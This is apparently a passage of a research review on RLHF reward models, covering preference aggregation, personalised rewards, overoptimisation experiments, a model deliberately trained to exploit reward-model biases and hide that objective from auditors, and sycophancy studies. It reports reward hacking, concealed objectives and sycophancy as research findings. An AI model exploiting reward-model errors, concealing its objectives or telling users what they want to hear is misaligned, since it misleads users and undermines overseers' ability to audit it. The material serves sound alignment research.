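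RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers pair responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion can be unbounded at any $t$. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same Bradley-Terry model to votes between anonymous language models. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often. They show that such a scheme can produce a badly misleading ranking, but they do not measure how misleading the actual leaderboard is.

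### When disagreement is symmetrical

The worst cases above combine a few users with strong preferences and many with weak ones. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examines what developers can learn from pooled comparisons if users' values are spread symmetrically around the average.

They first examine how the usual fit treats strong preferences. If each user's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the differences in features between compared responses are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the users' weights in which each user counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. A user who picks either response half the time has a variance of 0.25 on that pair, compared with about 0.01 for a user who picks one of them 99% of the time.

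A user's influence on the usual fit is this variance multiplied by the strength of their preferences. As preferences get stronger, the average variance falls roughly in proportion, so the user's influence levels off without disappearing, and a very strong preference counts for little more than a firm one. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores the users who care most. With a single feature and preferences of strength 1 and 10, the second user has about twice the influence of the first, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much.

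The usual loss makes the reward model match the proportion of votes for each response. The sign estimator instead scores the reward model only on how many comparisons it gets right, so its best fit follows the majority on each pair if a single ranking can do so. If users' values are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average value. The sign estimator then recovers the right ranking, whereas the usual fit can still be biased. Because the sign estimator's loss changes in jumps, in practice the team trains on a smooth curve and gradually sharpens it into a step.

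The team tested this on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a reward to each persona and treated the average of these rewards as the truth. The angle between the learned weights and the true average fell from 63° with the usual fit to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked against the average fell from about 12% to 8%.

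The researchers did not force these preferences to be symmetrical, so the method does not seem to depend on perfect symmetry. But the personas disagreed only mildly, with any two typically differing by 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a response. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers artificially increased the disagreement, but the original preferences all came from a language model. The method also fails in the Pell Grant example, where the gains and losses are far from symmetrical and the majority prefers the reply with the lower average value.

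### Several comparisons from one user

All of the methods so far treat each comparison as if it came from a different person. Keeping a user's comparisons together gives developers more information, even if they never learn who the user is. In the example with one special response, that response would win both of two comparisons by the same user 31% of the time, against 25% for an ordinary response. (This assumes that a user's answers are independent apart from their preferences.)

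The excess shows that the special response divides people, but not whether the minority loves or hates it. A third comparison would distinguish these cases. The special response would win all three 24% of the time if 20% of users loved it, and 19% of the time if 20% hated it and the rest slightly preferred it. Halpern and colleagues describe more general results in which two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population, provided those preferences relate to the responses' features in certain ways. They also suggest recording how long a rater takes to answer, since this may indicate how strong the preference is.

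Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. Developers choose the number of groups, and the algorithm sorts raters into them by repeating two steps. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best explains their comparisons, then refits each group's reward model to its members' comparisons. Once the groups settle, developers train one policy to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

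Suppose a group with 70% of users values three responses at 1, 0 and 0.6, and the other 30% value them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Maximising average reward selects the first response, which averages 0.7 but gives the smaller group 0. Max-min training selects the third, which gives both groups 0.6. It would make the same choice if the smaller group had only 1% of users, so it protects small groups well but can greatly reduce everyone else's reward.

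The result also depends on where developers set the zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards, which is an arbitrary convention. If they add 1 to every reward of the smaller group, its reward is never below the larger group's. Max-min training then maximises the larger group's reward and switches to the first response. Developers need a common zero point, such as the reward of the reference model's responses, but they cannot get one from comparisons within each group.

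The number of groups is also hard to choose. Aouad and colleagues tested the grouping algorithm on their simulated personas, using it to estimate the average preference rather than to protect the worst-off group. Two groups gave a better estimate than one pooled reward model, but three or five did worse than two, perhaps because each group had less data or because the algorithm had settled on a poor division. The sign estimator did better than all of these, although it did not use the raters' identities.

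### Personal weights on shared features

Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) represents each user's preferences with a latent variable, a short list of numbers, instead of assigning users to groups. A neural network computes these numbers from some of the user's earlier comparisons. The reward model takes them as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users. The policy can also take them as an input, so it can write different responses for different users.

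Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler design. Their reward model gives each response a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$, and user $h$ has a personal weight for each one:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{h,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

During training, developers learn the features and the raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. Nobody has to name the features or explain their own taste. For a new user, the developers keep the features fixed and learn only that user's weights, by ordinary logistic regression on a few comparisons. They can then use the personal reward to choose among several responses from an existing language model, without training a new policy for each user.

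Barreto and colleagues tested the design with simulated raters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons. GPT-4 had scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and each simulated rater weighted these scores differently. In the first test, each of 120 raters gave most weight to one quality. Responses that scored well on one quality often scored well on the others, so an ordinary reward model predicted the preferences of two of three new users fairly well, and personal weights added little. Personal weights clearly improved predictions for the third user, whose preferences were least like those of the raters.

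For the second test, the researchers chose raters in groups with opposite preferences. The ordinary reward model did no better than guessing, because the opposing labels cancelled out. The reward-feature model predicted the new users' preferences about as well as before. With ten comparisons from each new user, it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on two of the three users and about equally well on the third, although both language models had the same ten examples in their prompts. Both language models are now old, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what current ones could do with ten examples.

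In a third test, raters cared about simple properties of the text, such as its length or number of adjectives. The researchers took 30 comparisons from each new user and used the personal reward to choose the best of up to 40 responses to each prompt. For one user, the personal reward's choice was better than the ordinary reward model's in 66% of the cases where the two choices differed in quality.

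These results are good evidence that the method can separate opposed preferences that pooling cancels out. But the simulated raters followed exactly the kind of weighted sum that the model assumes, and they never lost attention or changed their minds. The researchers came closer to real disagreement by using eight public reward models as raters and keeping only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. They trained on seven of the raters and treated the eighth as a new user. With enough comparisons from the new user, personal weights matched or clearly beat the ordinary reward model, and the gains were clearest for raters with minority preferences.

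In the one direct comparison, variational preference learning, which adds a latent variable, had no clear benefit over the simpler reward-features method. Poddar and colleagues reported 61.49% accuracy on UltraFeedback for variational preference learning. Barreto and colleagues followed that test as closely as they could and got 61.61% with reward features. Both figures are for new responses judged by raters already in the training data, so neither measures how well the methods would work for new users.

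### Too few comparisons from each person

Tests on real raters have been less encouraging. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used labels from OpenAI's summarisation project, which record who made each comparison. Shashidhar and colleagues divided 21 raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a model trained on the pooled data. All three were close to guessing, and Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary. Because the pooled model was so weak, gains of about one percentage point over it are little evidence that the groups reflect real differences in taste.

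PRISM makes larger tests on real people possible. It has ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries and lets researchers separate them by person, which personalised reward models require. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found unstable ratings in PRISM. A pooled reward model can average out some of that noise across people, but a personal one fitted to a few ratings may reproduce the noise as if it were the person's preference.

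Even a consistent tendency is hard to detect from ten comparisons. Suppose a user prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time, and all ten comparisons test length. In about 15% of such samples, the user will pick the shorter answer five times or fewer, so the data will show either no preference or a preference for longer answers. Barreto and colleagues often used 32 features, and ten comparisons are not enough to determine 32 separate weights. Reward features reduce this problem because they are learned from everyone's data, but they may miss a preference that no training rater had. Developers could start each user at the population's average weights and adjust them only as evidence accumulates, though this would serve unusual users poorly at first.

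### Weights for a shared policy

Personal rewards do not determine what to do when one policy has to serve everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for people whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features. It summarises all of a policy's effects on users in one list of numbers, called the policy's impact. Each entry measures how much more of one feature the policy delivers than a model that chose at random. A person's gain from the policy is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. Several ideas of fairness then become different ways of searching the same set of possible impacts.

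A small example with invented numbers shows the choice. Suppose two users disagree on the issue raised by half of all prompts and agree on the issue raised by the other half. On the disputed issue, the first user values one answer 4 points more than the alternative, and the second values it 2 points less. On the agreed issue, both value the right answer 1 point more than the wrong one. All the policies below give the right answer on the agreed issue.

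| Rule for the policy | First user's answer on the disputed issue | First user's gain | Second user's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total gain | 100% of the time | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Highest total gain with nobody worse off than under random choice | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Highest gain for the worst-off user | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

More accurate reward models would not show which row to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the last rule is the strictest case of limiting harm. They also consider a random dictatorship, which picks a person by lot and follows that person's preferences. In this example, an even lottery produces the same gains as the last row, with the advantage that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. A single policy can produce the same expected gains without a lottery.

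Measuring gains against random choice provides the common zero point that max-min training needs, but it does not make the sizes of different people's rewards comparable. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates how strongly a user prefers a response from how consistently they choose it, so a user who clicks carelessly appears to care less than one who answers attentively. If the two users' rewards were added together, the careless user would count for less even if they had more at stake. Developers can rescale each person's rewards to the same range, but that assumes everyone cares equally.

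### Personal mistakes

Personalisation caters to a user's mistaken beliefs as well as their tastes. In the small model from the first section, pooling 40 equally weighted raters reduced the typical personal bias from 1 to about 0.16. Fitting a reward model to one user leaves it at 1. This is the aim of personalisation if the bias is a preference for short answers. But if the user believes a popular medical myth, the personal reward will favour answers that repeat it, even if most other raters would have marked them down. Neither pooling nor personalisation removes errors that all raters share.

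Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit it. A similar problem arises in Barreto and colleagues' experiments, where one simulated user gives a quality a negative weight and so prefers responses with less of it. They suggest restricting either the features or the weights that users can have, to keep a model in line with ethical norms and scientific consensus. A developer could, for example, let users differ over length and tone but give truthfulness the same positive weight for everyone. The shared part of the reward would still depend on raters who can tell whether an answer is true.

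## Experiments that isolate the reward model's own errors

Developers fit both pooled and personal rewards to a limited number of comparisons, so either can be wrong about responses that no rater has judged. This is the error $e$ in the small model from the first section. To measure it separately, researchers need to check the reward model against whatever supplied its labels. Some have asked raters from the original pool to judge the trained policy's responses. Most have replaced the raters with a second reward model whose scores count as correct by definition.

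### A summariser under a weaker KL penalty

In the summarisation experiment that Davis cited, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained a series of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's summaries kept rising, while the raters' actual preference rose and then fell.

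The paper includes samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model had reached 250 nats. Summaries were meant to be under 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token. At that level, the policy typically made each token it chose about 180 times as likely as the supervised model did. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with "pls". The other samples follow much the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend, though the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

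The reward models from this project were good by ordinary measures. On summaries of news articles, the largest one tested agreed with a rater 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias like this lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary summaries, but a policy trained against the reward model can exploit it in every summary it writes.

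Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the summaries being compared. ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the supervised model's summaries, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time on that policy's summaries.

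Wentworth objected that the penalty experiment uses human ratings as its standard. The reward model's score and the judgements of new raters from the same pool both contain the shared error $c$, so comparing them cancels $c$, however large, and leaves mostly $e$.

The fall in the raters' preference is therefore strong evidence of reward-model error. The earlier rise is harder to interpret, because the summaries may have improved or may have appealed to a mistake that the raters shared. Favouring longer summaries may be one such mistake. The project's final policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and controlling for length reduced the rate at which raters preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. Longer summaries may be more complete, so this does not prove that the raters were wrong, but asking more raters from the same pool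 could not settle the question.

### A reward model in place of the rater

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) removed the shared error from the experiment. Measuring a whole curve precisely would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called it the gold model. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them.

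This set-up effectively has one rater, who never makes a mistake and whose judgement defines quality. If a response has a high proxy score and a low gold score, the proxy must be wrong.

The researchers optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

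The paper illustrates this selection with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Responses sampled | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
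| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer with ten samples but a tornado with a hundred. Gold scores for a single question vary like this, and the trend becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions. The method also does not account for the gold model's own errors. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake, but the experiment has to treat it as correct.

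Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They note that overoptimisation also comes from a mismatch between the labels and what people want, and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Wentworth's objection therefore applies to their experiment too. But because the shared error is zero by design, the measurements isolate the effect of $e$.

### The two fitted curves

The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the average gold score followed

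$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly it wears off. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$, where the gold score is $bd$.

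The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the next table uses round numbers for illustration.

| | Best-of-$n$ with $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | Reinforcement learning with $a=0.5$, $b=0.16$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 (about 1,400 samples) | 70 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 518 |

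Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 can mean heavy optimisation with best-of-$n$ and very little with reinforcement learning. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ before collecting them. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of training, because it implies an infinite slope at $d = 0$.

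The two coefficients may correspond to different kinds of reward-model error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed and that both average zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, so the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Noise of this kind can make the gain smaller than expected, which affects $a$, but it cannot make the gold score fall.

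A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mainly responsible for $b$. The Pong agent that played endless volleys had the same problem.

### Larger reward models, more data and repeated training

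Larger proxies made overoptimisation milder. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was almost the same for all proxy sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because the KL divergence at the peak grows exponentially with $a/b$. In the illustration above, lowering $b$ by a tenth doubles that divergence from 70 to 140 and raises the best gold score from 1.34 to 1.71.

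More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size performed close to guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Reusing the same data did not make up for the shortage. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Davis mentioned this result when asking Wentworth for details of the rumour that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. The result is some evidence against the idea that larger policies automatically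 exploit a reward model more, but it doesn't address the rumour, because the experiment had no rater mistakes to exploit. Two sizes are also weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. This suggests that in the summarisation experiment, too, a strong penalty may have helped only by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The researchers caution that the result could depend on their training settings. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert still describes the penalty as the main control that developers use in practice.

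Developers can also collect new comparisons and refit the reward model as the policy changes. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same after each refit, the gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

In the reinforcement-learning illustration, four rounds would raise the gold score at $d = 8.4$ from 1.34 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail for very large $k$ because it predicts unlimited gains there. The formula is consistent with the Atari results, where continued labelling prevented agents from persistently exploiting the reward model. New rounds would not correct a shared error, since the new labels would contain it too.

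The experiments probably underestimate overoptimisation in real training. The conference version of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* states that the method gives only a lower bound and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The two models are language models of the same type, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which do not show up as a difference between their scores.

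Anthropic has used a check that relies more directly on human judgement. As Lambert describes it, the company divided its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. A growing gap between the scores reveals errors that come from the particular comparisons used in training. The check misses errors that both models make because they have the same design, and errors that raters share, because these are present in both halves.

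### Several reward models and a cautious score

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this by training five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They compared three ways of combining the five scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$:

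$$\text{mean}, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{variance}.$$

Suppose four of the models give a strange response 0.5 and the fifth gives it 3, while all five give an ordinary response 0.8. The strange response has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.8, so one faulty model is enough to push the policy towards it. The minimum is 0.5 for the strange response and 0.8 for the ordinary one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty produces the same two scores, because the strange response's variance is 1 and the ordinary one's is 0. Both the minimum and the variance penalty therefore rank the ordinary response higher. The 2017 Atari system used only the mean for its reward.

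In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither of the cautious rules overoptimised. When a quarter of the labels were deliberately made wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters, the mean then overoptimised, but the cautious rules still did not. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles helped at every reward model size tested, so developers can combine them with a larger reward model.

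The wrong labels in this experiment were random, but real raters also share some mistakes. All five reward models would learn a shared mistake from the same data and agree about it, so the cautious rules would not penalise it.

The five models may also share errors, because they start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more guarded about ensembles than Coste's team, concluding in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

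Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using one network with three separate output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design achieved gold scores similar to those of three complete reward models. It needed one pass through the data, while the complete models had three. However, the outputs share almost all of the network, so an error in the shared part is likely to affect all three.

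### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods. These methods have no proxy score, so the researchers instead measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the human-written ones in the dataset. The formula predicted these win rates well from $d$, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

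The DPO loss helps explain how this can happen. It depends only on how much the policy has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. If training cuts the chosen response's probability to a third and the rejected one's to a tenth, the loss falls, even though the policy now writes the chosen response less often. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may include poor ones that no rater saw.

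Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

This is weaker evidence of reward-model error than Gao's experiment, because GPT-4 did not supply the training labels. If GPT-4's judgments differ from the original raters', a policy could move closer to the raters' preferences while its GPT-4 win rate falls. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need comparisons by the original raters, or by a gold model that had labelled the training data.

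### How much optimisation the data can support

The proxies in Gao's experiment belonged to the GPT-3 family and are now several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), the team that proposed the sign estimator, ran a more recent test in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gold model was at least 17 times the size of any proxy, whereas Gao's gold model was only twice the size of the largest proxy. They studied how the best achievable gold score depends on $M$, the number of comparisons.

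Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly the selectivity of choosing among $e^K$ responses. Meanwhile, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and reveal nothing about any others. The improvement therefore cannot exceed

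$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to use.

This limit rises very slowly with more data. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, it is $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

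To test this range, the team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two was better from that proxy's data. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels reduced the fit to about 95% or 96%.

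These results are good evidence of sharply diminishing returns from data of a single kind. They are weaker evidence about why the gold score falls after its peak. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses a reward model that is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers the true reward on average. The limit on information therefore explains why improvement levels off, but the score falls only if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar responses.

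Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern with best-of-$n$ and when they reweighted sampled responses according to the exact solution that reinforcement learning approximates. They did not use human raters or train a policy, and they list both as the next things to test.

### A policy taught the reward model's tastes

In all of these experiments, optimisation can favour a reward model's mistakes even when the policy has no information about reward models. The summariser that wrote "pls" needed only to learn that such wording scored well. For the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic built a policy that did have this information. Four teams then tried to find out what the policy had been trained to do.

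In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing about fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations at the end of answers. Fresh raters would probably mark down a film recommendation in an answer about photosynthesis, because it is of no use to the person asking. Each bias counts here as a reward-model error that raters do not share.

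The next stage rewarded the model for acting on the biases. The original study used supervised examples and reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several responses, and an automated judge counted how many relevant biases each one acted on. Training favoured the responses with the highest counts. The researchers held out five of the biases by removing every example in which one of them was relevant or appeared in the response.

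The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five rewarded in training and five held out. DPO made the model act on both groups more often. Since training had never rewarded the held-out biases, the model must have used what the documents said about them. It had learned something closer to a general rule of doing whatever reward models are said to prefer than to a list of rewarded habits. Supervised training on high-scoring responses alone produced less of this generalisation.

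Measurements inside the network support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features. One feature was active when the model added a film recommendation, encouraged people to vote or used needless decimals, and also when it processed the documents about biases. This suggests that the model had linked these different behaviours. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so it is not specific to reward-model biases.

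The researchers also trained the model not to disclose this objective, to create a difficult test for auditing methods. They designed both the objective and the concealment, so the model is not evidence that ordinary RLHF produces either.

The study shows that a policy can represent what a reward model favours separately from what people want, and can act on the difference in cases where it was never rewarded for doing so. An ordinary policy receives only scores, which do not indicate whether a preference came from the raters or from an error in fitting the reward model to their judgements. It may still have some relevant information, because its pretraining text can include published research on the biases of real reward models, such as favouring longer responses.

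## Sycophancy and persuasive wrong answers

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model was right by definition, so its labels could not mislead the policy in the way human labels can. If raters share a preference for answers that agree with the user, an accurate reward model learns that preference too. The result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Raters may also fail to notice that a confident answer is wrong, and training then rewards whatever made it convincing.

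### What the comparisons favoured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more in line with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

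$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\phi_j\Big).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $j$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_j$ is the feature's weight. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

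Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response was chosen, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some checks. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to about 56%.

The regression is good evidence that raters rewarded agreement, but weaker evidence that they rewarded agreement with falsehoods. The questions to GPT-4 covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs, so a vegetarian recipe for someone who asked for one would count as a match. GPT-4 also judged which response was more truthful, and it may have missed some of the same errors as the raters.

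### Wrong answers that people preferred

To test false beliefs directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A language model wrote one paragraph correcting the user and one supporting the mistake. For the supporting paragraph, the researchers told the model to deceive subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up.

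People usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest of eight levels, the average worker chose the sycophantic answer more than 35% of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions (about 15 of 33).

The reward model's failure rate is therefore only about ten percentage points above the workers'. That gap looks like reward-model error, but two features of the design make its size uncertain. First, a reward model gives one verdict per pair, so a fairer comparison is with the majority of the five workers. If each worker were wrong independently 35% of the time on every pair, the majority would be wrong only 24% of the time, which would make the reward model's share of the error larger. Second, the researchers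 had selected the sycophantic paragraphs with another of Anthropic's reward models. Picking the best of 4,096 favours text that such models overrate, as in Gao's riddle with the tornado, so the test probably makes the reward model look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

The reward model also preferred the sycophantic paragraph to a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right," 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues didn't show these pairs to people, so it's unclear whether raters would have agreed. A rater might reasonably find a denial with no explanation unhelpful.

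All these rates are rough because, as the researchers accept, some of the claims they count as misconceptions may be true. For example, the hardest level includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least debatable.

### The same reward model, asked for the truth

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could pick less sycophantic responses with the same weights. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for accuracy and tells the assistant to ignore any mistaken beliefs. They used the reward model with and without this exchange to pick the best of up to 32 responses. The reward model consistently picked more sycophantic responses without the exchange.

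In a harder test, they sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. An ideal selector, which always picks a truthful response if there is one, returned a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because none of the samples was truthful. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Adding the request for truth helped somewhat, but the reward model still did far worse than the ideal selector.

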